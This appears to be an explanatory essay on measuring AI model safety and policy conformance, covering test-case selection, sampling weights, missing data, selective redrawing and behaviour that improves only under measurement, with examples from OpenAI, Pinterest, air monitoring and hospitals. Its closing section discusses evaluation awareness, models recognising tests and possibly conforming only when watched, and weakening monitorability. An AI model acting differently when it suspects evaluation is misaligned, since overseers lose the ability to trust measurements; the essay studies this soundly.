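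A changing mix of roads can also make a company look worse. Highways' share of FSD miles fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025. The overall collision rate fell by 20%, but with the 2024 mix it would have fallen by 26%. The shift away from highways has continued. Motorhead (2026) calculates in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that non-highway miles rose from 36% of the total in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, and describes a decline in miles per collision over the year. If FSD's collision rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, the rise in non-highway miles alone would have raised the overall rate by about 7%.

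### OpenAI's hard cases and its production estimates

AI developers often choose a segment because it is difficult. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. It measured the effect in production traffic and on tests of hard cases, and *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results for three areas. Each test had more than 1,000 conversations, and an automated grader judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI wants.

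| Area | Conformance on hard cases, before and after | Implied cut in violations on hard cases | Estimated cut in violations in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The third column is the relative drop in violations, calculated from the second column. In the first row, violations fell from 73% of cases to 8%, and (73 − 8) / 73 is 89%. The estimated improvement for severe symptoms and emotional reliance is larger on the hard cases than in production, while for self-harm it is slightly smaller. The self-harm comparison is looser because the production estimate reflects both the new model and other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside it.

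The hard-case results also depend on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two other difficult tests on self-harm, one about people who express an intention to harm themselves and one about requests for instructions. Between the same two versions of the model, violations fell by 47% on the first and 44% on the second.

The production estimates come closer to what users experienced, but OpenAI published the reductions without the underlying rates. A 65% cut could mean that violations fell from 10% of the relevant conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Someone deciding whether the model is safe enough would need to know which rates apply. The figures are also out of date, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced another change of ChatGPT's default model in August 2026.

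### Why hard cases favour the newer model

OpenAI says it built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Choosing cases this way makes sense, since a test that every model passes cannot show progress, but it puts the older models at a disadvantage and so tends to exaggerate the next model's improvement.

Take an assistant that fails on 3% of prompts overall. On a difficult tenth of prompts it fails 21% of the time, and on the rest it fails 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 prompts, it will fail on about 210 difficult ones and 90 easy ones. Its developer collects those 300 prompts as a test set and runs the same assistant on them again. The expected number of failures is now

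210 × 0.21 + 90 × 0.01 = 45

The assistant failed all 300 prompts on the first run and passed 85% of them on the second, although nothing about it had changed. This is regression to the mean. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a failure is due partly to the prompt's difficulty and partly to bad luck, which does not carry over to the second run. If the chance of failure varies between prompts with mean μ and variance σ², the expected failure rate when the failed prompts are rerun is μ + σ²/μ. If all prompts are equally difficult, σ² is zero and the rate returns to its usual 3%.

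Developers can remove this effect by rerunning the old model on the test before comparing it with the new one. In the example, the old model would then score 85% rather than zero. But a second bias remains, because each model has its own weak spots. Suppose the new version also fails on 3% of prompts overall, but a different, unrelated tenth of prompts is difficult for it. It will score about 97% on the 300 test prompts, against 85% for the old version, though neither is better overall. If the developer had built the test from the new version's failures, the scores would be reversed.

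These effects probably do not account for most of OpenAI's improvement. The August version of GPT-5 still failed 73% of the mental health cases when OpenAI retrospectively ran the new tests on it, which suggests persistent weaknesses rather than bad luck. The production estimates, which do not depend on a set of old failures, also show a large improvement. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model, although they compared it with the older GPT-4o. So the model probably improved a great deal, but for severe symptoms, 65% is a better guide than 89% to the change in everyday use.

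OpenAI warned that it had selected the test cases adversarially and that their error rates do not represent average production traffic. It has repeated the warning since. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. It says lower scores for two earlier models are expected because the attacks were designed to work on earlier models.

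OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published just over two weeks after the sensitive-conversations report, compares GPT-5.1 Instant with the October version of GPT-5. On the hard mental health cases, the conformance figure fell from 94.4% for the old model to 88.3% for the new one, so the violation rate roughly doubled. In early measurements on live traffic, the new model did slightly better than the old one, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that result. Both findings could be right because the samples differ. According to OpenAI, the hard cases are typically very long conversations that already contain bad responses from past models, whereas live traffic reflects what people actually do.

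Scores can also change between documents while the model stays the same. OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 at 50.7% on emotional reliance in October, but at 68.8% in its November table. It had said in October that the new tests might evolve. Comparing the August version's October score with the 94.5% that GPT-5.1 Instant scored in November would show a gain of 44 points, but 18 of those came from the change in the test.

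### Counting users or messages

OpenAI also estimated how common these conversations are, both as a share of users and as a share of messages. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these two figures measure slightly different things because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

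The rates per user are higher than the rates per message for the same reason that violations affect a larger share of conversations than of replies. One message is enough to count a user, even if the rest of their messages are about recipes or homework. The rate per user is better for estimating how many people need help. For example, 0.15% of a million weekly users is 1,500 people. The rate per message measures what share of the model's work is of this kind, and it gives more weight to people who write a lot.

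An overall conformance figure is also a poor guide to rare but serious situations, which need their own figures. If ChatGPT violated its rules in every one of the 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking, its overall conformance per message would be only 0.05 percentage points lower than if it handled them all perfectly. That difference is much smaller than the sampling error in a thousand graded messages.

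But a developer first has to find the segment. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and an automated detector catches 90% of those but also flags one in 1,000 ordinary messages. In a million messages, it will flag 90 genuine cases and about 1,000 false ones. If the developer calculates conformance over all flagged messages, more than nine in ten will be ordinary ones, which the model probably handles well. A stricter detector would flag fewer ordinary messages but miss more genuine cases. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and cautions that, for events this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers.

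### Test sets with a fixed mix

A fixed set of test prompts protects against Simpson's paradox, because every model gets the same mix. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, released in March 2026, contain 596 prompts covering all the policy sections of its spec. Guo and Wolfe report overall conformance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%.

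The test's fixed mix of prompts does not match real use. Each of the 225 focus areas gets between two and three prompts on average, however often it comes up in real conversations. The test leaves out images and agent tasks because OpenAI measures those internally with other tests, and most of the prompts are simple everyday requests. In the example with three segments, a test without agent tasks would miss about a third of the violations.

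Guo and Wolfe therefore recommend comparing models section by section instead of relying on the overall score. In almost all the main sections, GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, with a gap of at least 10 points and in one case almost 30. Different weights could change the size of GPT-5 Thinking's 17-point overall lead over GPT-4o, but would be unlikely to reverse it. The two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is much less certain. With 596 prompts, a score of 87% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and a different weighting might change which model comes first.

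OpenAI also reports a result closer to real agent work for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models faced the same kind of work, so a change in traffic cannot explain the difference. But the tasks reflect what OpenAI's own staff ask a coding agent to do. Customers who use the model for other jobs would need the flag rates for those jobs to work out what the improvement means for them.

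## Choosing how cases are drawn and which are left out

After choosing a week and a body of traffic, a developer may still have far more conversations than it can grade. Four common sampling rules let it estimate different things.

| Sampling rule | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | The conformance rate of all the traffic | Reliable rates for small segments |
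| Stratified sample with weights | The overall rate and a rate for each segment | Anything about a segment from which it draws nothing |
| Only what a classifier flags | How many flags are correct, and a minimum number of violations | How many violations the classifier missed |
| User complaints | What users object to, and how often they complain | How often violations occur |

### Random draws and weights

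A simple random sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so its conformance rate estimates the rate across all traffic without adjustment. But it contains few cases from small segments, such as the agent tasks in the earlier three-segment example.

A stratified sample avoids this by drawing separately from each segment. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations in a week, and the developer grades 400 short chats, 400 long conversations and 200 agent tasks.

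| Segment | Conversations | Graded | Violations found | Weight of each graded case | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 90,000 | 400 | 2 | 225 | 450 |
| Long conversations | 8,000 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Agent tasks | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 62 | | 1,250 |

A developer that forgot the weights would report 62 violations in 1,000 conversations, or 93.8% conformance. This figure is too low because agent tasks make up 20% of the sample but only 2% of the traffic. With the weights, the estimate is 1,250 violations in 100,000 conversations, or 98.75% conformance, which is the true rate in this example.

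The weights come from a general formula called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Let πᵢ be the probability that case *i* enters the sample, and let yᵢ be 1 if the case violates the rule and 0 if it conforms. The estimated number of violations in all the traffic is the sum, over the graded cases, of

yᵢ / πᵢ

A short chat has a 400 in 90,000 chance of selection, so each violation found among the short chats counts as 225. The method is unbiased because a violation sampled with probability π counts as 1/π, so it contributes π × 1/π = 1 on average. This works only if the developer knows every selection probability and none is zero, because no weight can make up for a case that had no chance of selection.

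In the example, stratifying barely reduces the standard error of the overall figure, from 0.35 to 0.33 percentage points. It mainly improves the estimate of the rate for agent tasks, reducing its standard error from nearly nine points to 2.8.

### Flags and complaints

A developer that already runs a classifier over its traffic might grade only the conversations the classifier flags. Suppose 1,250 of 100,000 conversations contain violations, and the classifier catches 60% of these but also flags 1% of the conforming conversations. The developer grades about 1,740 flagged conversations and finds violations in 750. If it divides 750 by 100,000, it will report 99.25% conformance. If the classifier then deteriorates and catches only 40% of violations, the reported figure will rise to 99.5%.

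The developer can correct the estimate by also grading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. It should find about five violations in a sample of 1,000. Each sampled conversation represents about 98 unflagged ones, so the five violations add back roughly the 500 that the classifier missed.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a more flexible version of this method. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of each day's views that go to content that breaks a given policy. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

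views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from a classifier, and the constant ensures that every post has some chance of being selected. Pinterest then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its selection probability, as in the Horvitz-Thompson formula, to correct for oversampling risky posts. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

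Dobi and colleagues also simulated a deteriorating classifier. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence intervals widened by up to 63%. So when selection probabilities are known, a worse classifier makes the figure less precise, whereas in a flagged-only sample it makes the figure look better. Favoring high-risk items too strongly can also reduce precision. When they raised the risk score to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Pinterest keeps its rates confidential, so outsiders can assess the method but not the results.

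One study of AI systems also found random samples more informative than selected ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the violation rate in those replies to predict the rate after release, and compared this with predictions from a set of real prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. When the rate of a type of violation later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the random sample had the right direction 92% of the time, while those from the selected prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

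The random sample did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were more accurate than those from the selected prompts in six of nine categories, but overall they were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

Users select which cases appear in a sample of complaints. Suppose they report one in 20 insulting replies but only one in 2,000 false ones, because they seldom notice the errors. If the developer receives equal numbers of the two complaints, false replies are 100 times as common as insulting ones. Someone who asks for forbidden help and gets it also has little reason to complain. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

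Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, and they may come from people whom other samples miss. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users who have opted out of training can still rate a response, and that feedback covers the entire conversation.

### From a rate per reply to a risk per user

A violation rate of 0.1% per reply sounds low, but people receive many replies. If violations are independent, the chance that a user who receives 200 replies meets at least one violation is

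1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ = 18%

For someone who receives 1,000 replies, the chance is 63%.

Real violations probably cluster, since a person who raises a difficult subject once may well return to it. Suppose the 200 replies came in 20 conversations of ten, and in each conversation either all the replies conformed or all of them violated. The rate per reply would still be 0.1%, but only 2% of users would see a violation. The share could be at most 20%, if no user saw more than one violation.

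A developer therefore cannot calculate the rate per user from the rate per reply. It has to sample users and examine the replies each one received, which is why OpenAI's separate estimates per user and per message were useful. Dobi and colleagues call the equivalent measure for a platform "user reach" and leave it for future work.

The unit also affects which cases are drawn. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from users' messages, so a conversation with 50 user messages was 50 times as likely to supply a given case as a conversation with one. Drawing conversations first, then one message from each, would give more weight to messages in short conversations. On a platform, choosing between posts and views can matter even more. If one post in 100 breaks the rules and gets 10,000 views, while the other 99 get 100 views each, violations are 1% of posts but about half of all views.

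### Cases without a grade

Some conversations are sampled but never graded. The grader may return no verdict, a technical error may cut the output short, or the user may delete the chat before it is graded. Other conversations cannot be sampled, because the user has opted out or the developer does not keep a business customer's data.

These exclusions can cover a lot of traffic. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations and anything with a file attached. They also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the Codex coding agent and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. They caution that their rates best represent the traffic that remained. Privacy is a good reason for much of this, but people may well save their most sensitive questions for a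 Temporary Chat.

Without grades for the missing cases, a developer can still calculate how much they could matter. Let *m* be the share of cases without a grade, *p* the conformance rate among graded cases, and *q* the unknown rate among the rest. Then

true rate = (1 − m) × p + m × q

Since *q* must lie between 0 and 1, the true rate must lie between (1 − m) × p and (1 − m) × p + m. If 8% of cases are ungraded and 99% of the others conform, the limits are

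0.92 × 99% = 91.1% and 91.1% + 8% = 99.1%

The range is always as wide as the share of cases left ungraded, however many other cases the developer grades. In this example, the violation rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 8.9%. A developer that publishes 99% conformance without this range assumes that ungraded cases conform as often as graded ones.

The extremes are unlikely, but the formula also gives the conformance rate the ungraded cases would need to support a particular claim. For the true overall rate to be at least 98%, at least 86.5% of the ungraded cases must conform. The developer could check this by having people review a random 200 of them. If 90% of those conformed, the overall estimate would be 98.3%, and the uncertainty about the ungraded cases would add a standard error of only 0.17 points.

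That remedy is not available for conversations that nobody may read. If they make up 30% of traffic and the conformance rate on the rest is 99%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 69.3% to 99.3%, a range too wide to be much use. It is then better to limit the claim to the traffic covered and state its share of the total.

An outside source can sometimes show whether the missing traffic is likely to differ. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three of the models, the violation rates were on average within roughly a factor of three of the production rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agent tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat. Rates from ordinary chats may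 therefore be a reasonable guide to other chats but a poor guide to traffic from an excluded coding agent.

### Missing air-pollution readings

Gaps in the data are most dangerous when the people collecting it can predict which cases will look bad and have a reason to leave them out. Air monitoring in the United States creates this risk. State and local agencies run the monitors and report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and areas that fail its standards may face costly pollution controls.

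An air-quality agency must generally report at least 75% of scheduled readings. This limits how many readings can be missing, but not which ones. Suppose the air contains 8 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on three quarters of days and 14 on the rest. The true average is 9.5, above the annual standard of 9. If the readings from all the more polluted days are missing, the agency still meets the 75% requirement, but the average it reports is 8, which is below the standard.

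The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) describes evidence of such gaps. In 2022 the EPA's air quality office used nearby monitors and modelled estimates to estimate pollution when readings were missing. It found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites had a higher share of missing readings on high-pollution days than on other days. In its own analysis of monitors that were supposed to run every day, the Office of Inspector General found that modelled pollution was about 4% higher on average when they were off. At eight of these sites, adjusting for the local difference would change the result from meeting the fine-particle standard to failing it.

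These findings show a risk of strategic gaps but do not prove that anyone created them. Among more than a thousand sites, some would show the pattern by chance. The inspectors found no improper use of the codes that agencies enter to explain missing readings, and no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA office responsible for air quality did not find the pattern across the network as a whole. It said that its own analyses did not support the report's findings, but it did not share those analyses.

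Routine checks would probably not settle the matter. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points. The inspectors estimated that the agency's fine-particle data for the three years covered contained 446,004 entries, including 2,964 codes for missing readings.

For some sites with too many gaps, the EPA can fill in the missing values with the highest ones reported. This is cautious, although a missing reading could have been higher still. The equivalent for a conformance figure is to count every ungraded case as a violation, which gives the lower limit calculated above. A developer could also copy the air quality office's method and publish how the ungraded cases differ from the graded ones, since it may know the length, language and product of a conversation it cannot grade.

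### Two reports of the same decisions

Comparing a company's separate reports of the same activity can also reveal omissions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to record each moderation decision, such as removing a post, in a public database and to publish summary reports. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared the database with the summary reports for eight social media platforms, using all 353 million records from the database's first 100 days.

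X, formerly Twitter, filed 466,400 records in those 100 days, but its summary report listed 2.05 million actions in just 54 days. The periods overlap only in part, but at the report's pace the database should have received about eight times as many records. An innocent explanation may be that X left out actions against accounts for spam or manipulation, which made up about 1.89 million of the actions in the report. That would account for the shortfall, but a reader of the database alone would not know that these actions were missing.

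Other differences are harder to explain. X marked none of its database records as involving automation, but it reported that automated systems took 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of those on accounts. TikTok reported that 45% of its content removals were automated, compared with 95% in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported that most of their content removals were automated, but they labelled none of their database records as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues think Meta may read "fully" differently because its staff check the systems' accuracy, a reading the researchers disagree with.

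Some of the confusion came from the database's design, which at first had no way to mark an account as the target of a decision. The platforms also had only a few months to adapt to the final format. None of the eight filled in the optional language field, so nobody could use the records to study how moderation differed across Europe's languages. Even so, the comparison was possible only because the platforms had to publish individual records as well as totals.

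### Drawing again after a bad result

A random sample is trustworthy only if the developer keeps whatever it draws. Suppose an assistant conforms in 97% of its 100,000 weekly conversations, and the developer grades random samples of 1,000 until one shows at least 98% conformance. About one sample in 30 will do so by chance, so the developer can eventually publish 98%.

Redrawing also changes the selection probabilities. Every conversation should have a 1% chance of being in the published sample. But the developer discards any sample with more than 20 violations, so the one it publishes contains about 19 on average instead of 30. A violating conversation therefore has only about a 0.6% chance of being included. Weights that assume 1% will undercount violations, and a reader who sees only the published sample cannot correct the weights.

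If the developer redraws the sample once, and only when the first sample falls below 97%, the published figure will be about 0.2 points too high on average. Pooling the two samples instead of discarding the first would halve the error. A company that supplies the sample for its own audit faces the same temptation to redraw.

There can be good reasons to discard a sample, such as a software bug that let the developer's own test conversations into it. But the reason should concern how the developer drew the sample, not the result, and the developer should publish the discarded result too.

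When Pinterest's system detects an unusual change, the company grades the same sample again instead of drawing a new one, and experts review the cases that most influence the estimate. This avoids the bias of redrawing, but it could introduce a smaller bias if the company checks only bad results, because reviewers would remove false alarms from bad weeks without finding missed violations in good ones. Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, who can catch both kinds of error.

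### When the sample contains no violations

A sample without a single violation does not show that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent random cases contain no violations is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean conversations are consistent with a violation rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 violations a day at a volume of a million conversations a day. To support a claim of fewer than one violation in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 clean cases.

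Sheahan and Carroll use the same calculation to state the limits of their sample. In 100,000 conversations, a violation with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The rule also applies to repeated attempts at one prompt. The experiment in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* starts with harmful requests that a small model, Qwen 3 4B, refused 100 times out of 100, then separates those that succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never do. A hundred refusals rule out only success rates above about 3%, so such a request could still succeed as many as 3,000 times in 100,000.

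The rule of three assumes that the grader would have recognised a violation. If it misses one in three, the limit rises to 4.5/n. False alarms have the opposite effect and can swamp a very low rate. Dobi and colleagues consider a true violation rate of 0.1%, with a grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly fails 0.1% of conforming cases. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 99.9% = 0.19%

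or almost double the true rate. If the developer has estimated both kinds of grader error on a random sample that people have checked, it can undo the distortion:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Some violations are too rare to appear reliably in any random sample of practical size. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million, so OpenAI still searches for such failures with tests designed to provoke them.

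## Behaviour that improves only while it is measured

A published figure can be too high if the developer's staff know when the measurement will take place and run the system more carefully until it is over. This can happen even if the developer chooses a fair window, counts all its traffic and draws a random sample. Suppose a developer grades conversations only in the first week of each quarter. Its engineers might hold back risky updates until the second week, while extra staff watch for faults. Nobody has picked the week for its result, and the figure is correct for that week, but it is a poor guide to the other 12 weeks of the quarter.

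If the developer measures 5% of days, and the assistant conforms 99% of the time on those days and 95% of the time on the rest, the true rate is

0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 95% = 95.2%

The published 99% is 3.8 points too high, and the true violation rate of 4.8% is nearly five times the published one. The rule for a traffic segment left out of the count applies to days as well. If *f* is the share of days measured, *m* the conformance rate on those days and *u* the rate on the others, and every day has the same amount of traffic, then

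overstatement = (1 − f) × (m − u)

Measuring more days reduces the error slowly. With 20% of days measured, the error is still 3.2 points. As with other selection bias, grading more conversations on the measured days does not reduce it.

Finding the gap requires data from days when nobody expected a measurement. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from each kind of day would easily reveal a gap between 99% and 95%, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.76 points. Detecting a gap between 97.5% and 97% would take about 8,200 from each. The best evidence on small effects of this kind comes from air quality and hospital care, where researchers have had much larger datasets.

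### One day in six

Many American air monitors record particle pollution on only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates before the year begins. The agency estimated in 1993 that daily monitoring costs about twice as much, at $41,000 per site a year. Local governments and factories have a reason to keep the air clean on the listed days because failing the standards is costly.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. The satellite passes over each morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block. From 2001 to 2013, pollution near 1,193 sites monitored one day in six was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. It was about level across the five unmonitored days and dropped abruptly on the monitored one.

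A gap of 1.6% means that the average over all days was about 1.3% above the average on monitored days, which would rarely matter. But the gap was over 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. When the air had been far cleaner than the limit, there was no gap. If a 7% gap lasted, and pollution at ground level followed the satellite measure, a county with an average of 14.5 on monitored days would pass even though its true average was about 15.3.

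There is strong evidence that the schedule caused the gap. The weekly rhythm of traffic and industry does not explain it, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to create one, either around monitors that ran every day or around more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants that had no regulatory standard, mostly on the same one-in-six schedule. At 490 sites that later closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor operated and disappeared afterwards. Pollution then rose on what would have been monitored days and hardly changed on the others, so polluters had probably been cutting emissions on monitored days instead of moving them to other days.

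It is less clear who made the cuts, because the satellite cannot trace pollution to a particular factory or official. Zou found that cities were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. But the schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings probably explain only a small part of the gap. A follow-up paper, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021), tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

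The gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant around sites that measured one day in three. The formula would give a much smaller reduction if *m* and *u* stayed the same, so more frequent measurement may also change behaviour, perhaps because short-term cuts are harder to keep up on twice as many days. Regulators often put the more frequent schedules in dirtier areas, however, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. Zou also found a significant response around one-in-three sites that were far from any daily monitor.

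### Hospitals during inspections

People can also behave differently during an inspection they did not expect. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them unannounced, so staff cannot prepare for the date, but they know about the inspection once it starts. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. All were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

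Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That would mean about 290 fewer deaths among the roughly 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks, with a confidence interval of about 25 to 540. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%.

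Since hospitals do not choose their inspection dates, the study comes close to a randomised experiment. Patients were similar in both sets of weeks and the number of admissions did not change significantly, so hospitals do not appear to have improved their results by turning sicker people away. Barnett and colleagues also shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times and recalculated the change in mortality each time. The real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes calculated from shuffled dates. Inspections therefore probably caused the drop, though its size is uncertain.

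It is harder to say how they caused it. The study found no significant change in *C. difficile* infections or in the patient-safety measures it examined. According to Jake Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, the researchers suggest that doctors and nurses were more vigilant under intense observation.

The lower mortality in inspection weeks was a real benefit to patients, and nothing in the study suggests that hospitals were trying to deceive anyone. But mortality in those weeks would slightly understate mortality in the rest of the year. An AI auditor who arrived unannounced and watched live traffic for a week could have the same effect on a developer's staff. Grading a random sample of past conversations would avoid this, which is one reason to consider how unannounced checks select their cases.

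English emergency departments knew in advance which week the government would measure their waiting times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes reports that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations for that period. These measures could have improved a department's figure, but estimating by how much would require comparable waiting times from weeks that did not count. Banks have a similar incentive when only their balances at the end of a quarter count.

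### Known searches in Meta's ad library

An outside check can also be predictable because people know what the checker will look for. In December 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertising, in an investigation republished by Carrier Management. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms, as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity.

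According to the documents, Meta staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used most to find scam ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Reuters reported that this made the results regulators were likely to see look cleaner, and that Meta later used the method in other countries.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because the company also removes them from its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

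Stone is right that each deletion reduces the number of scams, but the regulators' test could still exaggerate the reduction. Suppose the platforms carry 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes 5% of the scams, yet the same searches now return none. The fall in user reports is better evidence of a general decline because it does not depend on which words regulators type. However, user reports have the weaknesses of any sample of complaints. Regulators could check for a general decline themselves by using new search terms.

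### Models that recognise a test

An AI model could behave differently under measurement even if the developer's staff change nothing, because it may recognise that it is in a test. This ability is called evaluation awareness. The developer need not intend it or even know about it, because the test itself may contain clues, and a made-up company or an oddly convenient chance to cheat could be enough. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Chow also reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

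In June 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of how much different kinds of conversation look like tests to a model. It asked GPT-5.2 to classify each conversation as real use or an evaluation.

| Source of the conversations | Share that GPT-5.2 labelled as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real production traffic | 5.4% |
| Past conversations replayed with a new model | 5.1% |
| Traditional tests, mostly with synthetic examples | Almost 100% |

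The first two rates are so close that the labels were almost useless for telling replayed conversations from real ones. OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about tests or oversight and found similar rates in real and replayed traffic. Besides helping to forecast behaviour, replays therefore give a model fewer clues that it is in a test.

Replaying agent tasks is harder, because the tools must respond as they would in real use. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools for a coding agent. At first, a discriminator, a model that tries to tell real runs from simulated ones, usually succeeded, and the simulated runs had a win rate of only 11.6% against it. After OpenAI gave the simulator more information, including the code as it stood when the original task ran, the win rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

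How much evaluation awareness could distort a conformance figure depends on two separate quantities. Let *a* be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, and *b* the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. If it conforms at rate *m* when it believes it is in a test and at rate *u* otherwise, and the cases are alike in other respects, then

test figure − real-use figure = (a − b) × (m − u)

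For illustration, suppose *m* is 99% and *u* is 95%. With GPT-5.2's labels, a traditional test would overstate conformance in real use by about (1 − 0.054) × 4, or 3.8 points, while replayed traffic would be wrong by about a hundredth of a point. The labels provide no estimate of the four-point gap assumed here. If GPT-5.2 behaved the same way whatever it believed, a traditional test would have no such bias, even though the model recognised nearly every case as a test.

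The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test before release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the finding in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding it is true, and neither proves that the model behaved differently as a result. The figure also comes from a single test and has no matching rate for real use. If the model raised the same question in 96% of real conversations, *a* and *b* would be equal and the formula would give no distortion.

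Low rates of written suspicion are only partly reassuring, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. OpenAI also cautions that its method may miss some kinds of undesired behaviour if future models write less legible reasoning.

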